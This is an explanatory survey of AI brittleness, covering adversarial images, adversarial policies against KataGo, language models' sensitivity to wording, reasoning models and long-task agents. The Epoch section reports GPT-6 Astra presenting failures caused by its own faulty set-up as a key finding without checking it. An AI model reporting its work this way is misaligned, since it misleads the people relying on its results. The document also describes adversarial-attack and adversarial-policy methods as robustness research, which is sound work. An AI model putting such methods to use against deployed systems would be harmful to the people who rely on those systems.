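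On this view, an adversarial example resembles the hospital token because training rewards any feature that predicts the label, and an attacker can change this one unnoticed. Later work has qualified the idea. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the hidden features respond to small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are, since a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from useful features alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a weakness in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes, so these features explain many adversarial examples but probably not all.

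### Training against the attack

The most direct defence is to train on adversarial examples. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after an attacker has done the worst that the rules allow:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no pixel of δ larger than ε

Here y is the correct label and δ is the attacker's change. The inner step finds the most damaging δ for the current network, the outer step adjusts the weights to resist it, and the two alternate throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues ran an early version on handwritten digits. Without adversarial training, a network misread 89.4% of the altered digits. With it, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%.

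The defence requires a lot of computation. If the inner step takes three rounds, as is common, each training step needs about four passes through the network instead of one. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also tends to fall. This makes sense if Ilyas and colleagues are right, because the network has to give up features that predict the label.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report figures for four strong classifiers, all adversarially trained. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255.

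| Classifier | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 28.8 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 25.0 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 18.7 points |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 17.4 points |

Accuracy under attack is a form of worst-case accuracy. These classifiers always give the same answer for the same image, so random errors do not widen the gap between ordinary and worst-case accuracy, as they can with language models. Changes that most people would not notice cause even the best of the four to misclassify more than a fifth of the images it had classified correctly.

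Classifiers that resist small changes may still sort pictures differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to search for pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion", say, and the other "race car". They made 1,008 of these pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The design makes a result near half almost inevitable, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches a given person's choice on every picture, so the average over all four classifiers used has to be 50%. Seventeen other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

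Multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, usually read pictures through an image encoder such as CLIP's, and they inherit its weaknesses. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) notes that imperceptible noise can substantially degrade their answers, and that such attacks also work on closed commercial models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found the original CLIP severely vulnerable. It tested a remedy that starts with an encoder adversarially trained on pictures and text at large scale, then trains the whole model around it. Under strong attack, this raised accuracy on questions about pictures by 11.7% compared with plugging a robust encoder into an existing model.

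Progress against one kind of attack often doesn't carry over to others. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that models with special robustness training often did worse on standard tests, and that their protection did not extend to other attacks and tasks. It also found that a recent encoder, SigLIP2, held up comparatively well across several kinds of altered image.

### A weak program that beat a superhuman Go player

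Perhaps image classifiers are fragile because they were never very good. Go programs are a useful test of this idea because they are far better than any human, they learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win, and an attacker can only make legal moves.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest program available to the public, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained an attacker by having it play thousands of games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

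Their first attacker won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the ring. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Having KataGo search more positions helped only somewhat. It still lost 72% of the games when it examined ten million positions per move.

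The attacker played Go very badly and lost to human amateurs, who easily saw the danger to the ring. Strong human players then learned the trick and beat KataGo and other top programs without a computer's help. KataGo's failure fits the definition of brittleness unusually well, because its average play was far above human level but it lost in a position an amateur could handle.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from ring positions, and the updated version defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

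- **Ring positions in training.** A new attacker with a larger, longer ring won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at a lower search setting.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final program nearly always beat the attackers it had already met. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.
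- **A different kind of network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. The new program reached the level of top human players and lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

The defences made attacks harder, and the 4% result shows that nine rounds gave real protection when the program had time to search. But the programs did not learn the general idea that a ring of stones can be surrounded. Each learned to handle the rings it had seen and struggled with variants that look much the same to people. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same weaknesses never exploits them. They also found that discovering new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so more efficient ways of finding attacks might change the balance between attack and defence.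 Versions of KataGo later than May 2024 may have improved.

These results make it hard to argue that brittleness disappears as a system becomes more capable. They are weaker evidence about language models, which learn from a wide range of human writing rather than games against themselves.

### Can adversarial images fool people?

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether adversarial examples, which had seemed to be a weakness only of machines, could also fool people. They altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the networks' input to imitate the human eye. Then they showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a flickering pattern, and asked them to choose between two options, such as cat and dog.

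The changes were as large as 32 of 255 steps, which is visible but seldom changes what someone sees when they have time to look. Any mess on a picture makes it harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers flipped the same pattern upside down before adding it. This left the picture equally messy but hardly affected the networks. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the controls, as did 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage.

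Veerabadran and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report an effect size for what appears to be the same experiment. The adversarial pattern raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points more than the flipped one did, a moderate effect (Cohen's d = 0.66, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation). They caution that the pattern might simply cover up important parts of the animal. With unlimited time, people still got 13.5% of the adversarial cats and dogs wrong, against 8.9% with the flipped pattern.

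The researchers therefore ran three more experiments with nearly 1,200 people, smaller changes (2 to 16 steps) and no time limit. Each person saw two altered copies of the same picture and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat, though often the picture showed no cat. About 53% to 57% of the time, people picked the copy that the networks rated closer to the named category, compared with 50% for guessing. The bias was small but reliable, and it grew with the size of the change.

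A network may confidently call an altered elephant a clock. A person who sees the same picture still sees an elephant, and leans very slightly towards the "clock" copy only when forced to choose between copies. People and networks seem to pick up some of the same faint signals but give them very different weight.

How much people and machines agree about adversarial images depends heavily on the test. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone found that people could often predict which label a machine would give to a strange image. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović and colleagues traced much of this agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial cues, helped by a short list of possible answers. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

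Adversarially trained networks have produced stronger effects on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), used such networks to find small changes to a picture that strongly disrupted what people saw or steered them to a chosen category. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) made pictures that pushed particular individuals towards different answers. Human vision therefore has weak spots close to ordinary pictures, and a network can help find them. Reznik and colleagues caution that finding them requires only a partial match between the network and human vision. This is consistent with their experiment, in which robust classifiers agreed with people on about two-thirds of the pictures.

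## Language models that depend on wording and familiarity

Language models learn from far more varied material than KataGo's games against itself, but some tasks and sentences appear in that material constantly and others hardly ever. A person who can decode a message by shifting each letter back 13 places can also shift by 12, whether the message is ordinary or strange. For language models, accuracy has often depended on how common the task and the answer are.

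### Why common answers win

As a language model learns from internet text, it gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and training raises the probability of the one that actually follows. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used Bayes' rule to work out what kinds of error this should produce:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

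The first factor on the right is how well an output fits the input. The second, called the prior, is how common that output is in general. Only one output fits a coded message, so the prior should make no difference. But a network seldom learns a code perfectly, so some wrong outputs seem to fit a little, and the prior can then determine which output the network gives.

Suppose a coded message decodes to a very unusual sentence, and the model must choose between that sentence and a more ordinary but wrong one. The correct sentence scores 0.9 for fit with the coded letters and has a prior probability of 0.001. The wrong sentence scores 0.1 for fit and has a prior of 0.1.

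Right: 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009

Wrong: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0100

The wrong sentence gets 0.0100 / 0.0109, or about 92% of the probability, even though the right one fits the letters nine times as well. A model that was better at decoding would avoid this error. If the wrong sentence's fit were only 0.0001, for example, the right one would get about 99%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should follow this pattern, not that models calculate the two factors.

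The researchers tested this on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, using a code that shifts each letter by 13 places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but only 13% when the researchers swapped in unlikely words and shuffled them. In one sentence with unlikely words, GPT-4 changed the odd name "Annathon" to "Annabeth".

How often people write about a task mattered even more. GPT-4 scored 82% for a shift of one place, 76% for three and about 50% for 13 when the answers were ordinary sentences, but below 3% for each of the other 22 shifts. People write about those three shifts most. One place is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used three, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Difficulty cannot explain the pattern, since shifting by two places is no harder than shifting by three.

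McCoy and colleagues found similar gaps in other tasks. GPT-4 correctly made a word from the first letters of the items in a list 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. It sorted words alphabetically with 80% accuracy and in reverse order with 32%. When it sorted numbers, where both directions are about equally common in text, it scored 82% in one direction and 80% in the other. In most of the tests GPT-4 had to answer without writing out its working, so the results show that rare tasks were harder for it but don't establish that it couldn't do them.

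### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

Nobody outside the companies can check exactly what GPT-4 learned from. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on a single puzzle. In the 15 puzzle, numbered tiles fill a four-by-four grid with one empty square, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. The experiment had four steps:

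1. Bhatia wrote each starting board as 16 tokens, one per square, and each move as the number of the tile that slides. Another token marked the end of the game. A complete solution was then a "sentence" in a language of 17 tokens.
2. An ordinary algorithm, the "teacher", solved a million random boards and so produced a million sentences.
3. A GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, learned to predict the next token in these sentences.
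4. Bhatia gave the trained model 3,000 new boards. It solved 2,998 of them, 2,996 with exactly the teacher's moves.

Memorization cannot explain that score, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave the model a board one move away from being solved, it made several needless moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved. The model assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence was no help in detecting the errors.

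Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. Yet every training sentence passes through a nearly solved board just before it ends. The model had learned what to do with such a board near the end of a long solution, but not when the same board appeared at the start. People, by contrast, usually learn easy boards before hard ones.

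Researchers call this mix of expert and poor performance jagged intelligence. Adding easy boards to the training data would presumably fix this case, but someone has to notice the gap first, as with MYCIN's cholera advice. A commercial language model learns from far more varied data, so its gaps are harder to predict from a toy example like this.

An earlier finding, the "reversal curse", also showed that a model's knowledge can closely follow the form of its training text. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Web pages usually mention such facts in the first direction, from celebrity to parent. The curse affected only facts that models recalled from training, and they could use a fact in either direction when it was in the prompt.

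### Old sums with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school arithmetic problems. Models may have seen some of its test questions during training, which would inflate their scores. To check, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024).

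Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new ones. Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it more. The overall drop was negligible for GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama3-8B.

Scores also varied between the 50 sets of new questions, by more than 12 points for the model Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought that the scores of a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much. But if a pupil slipped at random on one question in five, their best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 equally hard questions would typically be about 18 points apart.

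A second test added a detail that didn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama3-8B and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested. It fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, and substantially for o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. Showing the models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question did not help most of them.

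The researchers suggest that nearly every number in the training problems was needed for the answer. If so, using every number would be a shortcut, like relying on the hospital token in the X-rays. The researchers did not report testing people on these questions, and children can make similar mistakes. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble found that many young pupils calculated a ship captain's age from the number of sheep and goats on board.

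Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models and judged that conclusion premature. Their statistical method accounted for some templates being harder than others and treated the 50 versions of a question as related rather than independent. With this method, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

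The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Large numbers can cause errors even when a model has the right method. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* explains that multiplying large numbers requires carrying digits and keeping partial results until the end, and that more complex calculations are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

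The remaining failures had no single cause. One small model, phi-2, no longer showed a significant drop when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that its problem was calculation. Imitation of familiar text seemed the best explanation for only two models. However, a nonsignificant result does not prove that there was no drop, and 100 original questions are too few to detect small drops reliably. The study also did not test questions with irrelevant details, so its objections do not apply to the kiwi result, and it tested no models newer than those in the 2024 study.

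### Typos, spaces and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues released Brittlebench in March 2026 and revised it in October. It tests newer models on a wider range of changes. The researchers took six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, plus GSM8K and a programming test, and altered the questions in four ways:

- **Word changes:** typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and missing small words such as "the".
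- **Padding:** strings of spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the question.
- **Added context:** a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases:** rewordings by GPT-4o.

The table gives average accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests, followed by the drop in percentage points caused by the most damaging single change of each type. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

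| Model | Original accuracy | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Larger and better models are less affected by padding. Putting quotation marks around the question halved the accuracy of the smallest model but lowered that of the two commercial models by less than two points. Word changes affected all five models about equally. The typo test was severe, with each word having a 50% chance of being altered, and the researchers did not measure how much such typos slow down or mislead people. Most models handled paraphrases well, but GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by rephrasing them in more standard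 language.

These figures are drops in average accuracy, so in each row the gap between original and worst-case accuracy must be at least as large as the biggest drop. By the researchers' brittleness score, answers that flipped between versions accounted for about half of the variation for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. A single change also altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, so a narrow lead on a leaderboard may depend on how the questions were formatted.

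On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B fell from 65% to 20% with padding, while Llama 3.3-70B fell only from 54% to 49% and rose to 66% with added context. Both starting scores are surprisingly low for school arithmetic, so the answer format may have been part of the problem. On the programming test, word changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37% to under 1%, largely because the model copied the broken spacing into its code and wrote things like "return numbe r". The programs would not run, but the intended logic was often intact, so the score makes the failure look worse than it was.

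### Sorting the failures

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey from February 2026, classify failures in two ways. One is by the reasoning involved: intuitive judgement, formal reasoning such as logic and mathematics, or reasoning about the physical world. The other is by the type of failure:

- **Fundamental failures** come from the design or training of language models and affect many tasks. For example, earlier information in a prompt interferes with a model's recall of later updates, much more than it does in people.
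- **Application-specific limitations** are weaknesses in one area, such as working out what another person believes.
- **Robustness issues** occur when a model seems competent but gives different results after minor changes.

Robustness issues come closest to brittleness, but the categories overlap. Song and colleagues classify models' sensitivity to the order and framing of information as a fundamental failure that shows up as a robustness problem. They trace it to human writing that contains the same biases, a network design that processes text in order, and later training on the preferences of biased human raters. People are also swayed by order and framing, so not all of these failures count as brittleness.

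According to the survey, language models have made real but incomplete progress on "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe or intend. GPT-3 failed most of the standard tests. GPT-4o and o1-mini could pass many of them, but small changes to the tests still caused failures.

### What reasoning models have changed

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on the September 2024 version of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. The model formed words from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, while GPT-4 had scored 3% on the second-letter task. Working through a code letter by letter should make the right answer fit much better than any wrong one, which reduces the prior's influence in the Bayes calculation.

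The gap returned when the tasks became harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1-preview had to compare later letters, it sorted the words much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the cipher test, its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. It also used more hidden reasoning tokens on improbable answers, a sign that they were harder for it even when it got them right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a preference for probable text may affect the reasoning itself, or the choice between lines of reasoning.

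Brittlebench tested whether written reasoning also makes a model less sensitive to damaged questions. Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 answer with and without writing out its steps, on original questions and on versions with typos, missing small words or extra spaces. They excluded answers that their software could not read. Accuracy fell from 92.0% on the original questions to 89.2% on the damaged ones without written steps, and from 93.0% to 90.6% with them. Written reasoning raised accuracy on both sets of questions but reduced the drop by only 0.4 points, from 2.8 to 2.4.

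Writing out the steps helped unevenly. Across nearly 84,000 questions, it corrected 4.1% of the answers and made 1.7% wrong, with little improvement on a mathematics test and a test of common misconceptions. The researchers had GPT-5 rate the quality of each written solution to find out when reasoning helps. Damaged questions led to slightly worse reasoning, and worse reasoning was associated with wrong answers. They concluded that reasoning protects a model mainly when the damage to the question does not also harm the reasoning. This is plausible, but GPT-5 was given the correct answer while rating, so its scores may partly reflect whether the reasoning led towards that answer.

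By September 2024, reasoning models had largely overcome their handicap on rare versions of simple tasks. However, o1-preview still did worse when the correct answer was improbable, and damaged wording still affected Claude Opus 4.5, though less. Neither result shows how the leading models of late 2026 would do, and GPT-5's figures are a poor guide to what it can do with more time because they come from its minimal setting. Long problems are also difficult because errors can build up over many steps, as the "Illusion of Thinking" puzzles of 2025 illustrated.

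Models can now also hand part of a problem to an ordinary program, a remedy McCoy and colleagues suggested in 2024. Math Misery?'s *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (2026), a mathematics blog post, describes a September 2026 attempt. The puzzle has a board of 91 hexagons, each containing a number, and the solver has to cover all but the central one with a chain of paths that each add up to 20. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote a C program and returned a valid solution, while ChatGPT gave up, possibly because it ran out of time.

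A program applies the same procedure however rare the numbers are, which removes one source of the failures McCoy and colleagues found. But the model still has to turn the question into the right program. In the kiwi problem, a program that subtracts the five small kiwis will return the wrong answer, 185, every time.

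## Agents on long tasks and in unfamiliar surroundings

A language model that answers a question can go wrong once. An agent that repairs a program or runs a shop may take hundreds of actions, and one bad action can spoil the rest. If each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is:

P = pⁿ

### How small errors add up

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient example. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023:

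0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36%

0.9999¹⁰²³ ≈ 90%

Someone watching single moves could hardly tell these two players apart, yet one usually fails and the other usually succeeds.

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A player who gets 99% of moves right will solve five disks 73% of the time, six disks 53%, seven 28%, eight 8% and nine less than 1%. On a graph, the player seems to lose the ability at around seven disks, even though the error rate per move never changes.

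The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the player makes one mistake per 1,000 moves but checks each move and corrects nine mistakes in ten, the error rate falls to about one in 10,000, and the chance of solving ten disks rises from 36% to 90%. Programming agents can check their work in this way by running tests, but some mistakes, such as emailing the wrong customer, cannot be undone.

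An agent's errors are often not independent. An agent that has misread the rules may get every move wrong, and trying again will not help. An agent that understands them may do much better over a long task than one would expect from its average success rate per step.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models break down on long puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

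- **Tower of Hanoi**, as above.
- **Checker Jumping**, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides.
- **River Crossing**, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- **Blocks World**, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each had 25 attempts at every size of puzzle, usually with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a program checked every move. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. The researchers tried putting the solution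 method in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and it did not help with either.

Independent errors at a fixed rate can't fully explain this collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. If "almost perfect" means 97%, it got about 99.9% of moves right, and at that rate it would have solved eight disks about 78% of the time. But from eight disks upwards, nearly all the solutions in its reasoning were wrong. With 12 disks it made its first mistake before move 50, although with ten it got past move 100. It also failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and McCoy and colleagues had explained GPT-4's trouble with rare codes in a similar way.

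Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving skills and might face "fundamental barriers". They acknowledged that the puzzles cover only a narrow range of reasoning.

A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), soon followed. Its human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply makes three main objections, some stronger than others.

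One objection concerns the length of the answer. The models had to write out every move, and the reply argues that they could partly predict that they would run out of room. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks would take 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. Eight disks would take only about 2,500, so the limit cannot explain the failures there. Several models could also write a short program that printed the moves for 15 disks. This shows that they had learned the method, though this textbook exercise had probably appeared many times in their training data.

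The objection about River Crossing is decisive for the cases it covers. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, so the researchers had marked models as failing when success was impossible. The reply also points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a simple rule gives each one, whereas even a short River Crossing puzzle requires a search.

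Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles in July 2025. Models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable versions. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could work in smaller stages. The original paper was wrong about one of the most striking failures it reported and at least partly right about another. The original paper also did not test people, who would surely make mistakes too if they had to write out 1,023 moves without seeing the disks.

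### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, mostly at the company Cognizant, reported a perfect solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small and fairly cheap language model. The system worked like this:

1. It split the task into single moves. For each move, the model saw only the current position, the previous move and the method for choosing the next one.
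2. It asked for the same move several times and counted the answers as votes.
3. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were signs of confusion.
4. It accepted a move once that move was a set number of votes ahead of any other.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. If a move needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability

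1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three, the system picks a wrong move about once in a million moves, which gives it about a 34% chance of a perfect run with 20 disks. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99% and requires roughly one more vote per move. So a model that would almost certainly fail alone can complete a million steps as part of a larger system.

The method depends on the researchers already knowing how to divide the task into small pieces and giving the model the rule for each piece. The votes also have to be independent enough for the right answer to win, and on many tasks they may not be. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports tests of agents that had to apply company policies. When models from two different labs failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline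 of 30%. If most voters misread a policy in the same way, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

### Measuring how long a task agents can do

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. One way to write the curve is:

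P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the formula gives 80%.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. With these horizons, b is about 0.8, and the curve predicts 90% success on tasks of about nine minutes and 17% on tasks of 16 hours.

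This curve is flatter than compounding error would make it. If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. It failed some tasks much shorter than that and completed some much longer ones. METR's breakdown of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours helps explain this. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its unreliability therefore came more from particular tasks it could not do than from random slips. Those failures could be due to brittleness or simply to a lack of ability.

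The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that this curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. However, a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised may care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

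A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, by how long they take people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each task, so an employee who already knew the project would be quicker. The tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

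By 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR warned in May that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January included measured human times for only five of the 31 longest. After Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (quoted in Understanding AI).

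METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks on November 20, 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In early 2025, the 50% horizon of the leading models was about 50 minutes.

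The models did less well on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A program can supply that signal for code or a calculation, but it is much harder to supply for a choice of research direction.

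### Agents at real work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. It marked the results against the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in the October round. Each met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

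In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, without checking whether its own set-up had caused the surprising result. The code ran, no test program would have flagged the mistake, and every later step built on it. When Fable 5.1 made a chart, it had many examples of Epoch's style to copy but still produced a cluttered graphic, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

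Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's combined index of AI benchmarks. The standard is demanding because one serious flaw fails a piece of work. Still, models are getting closer to it on some tasks. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

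Agents are also improving quickly at freelance work, but they still fail often. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web design, and human judges compare the results with a professional's work. When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, about twice the figure for Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the rise may come from the harnesses, which the testers improved at the same time.

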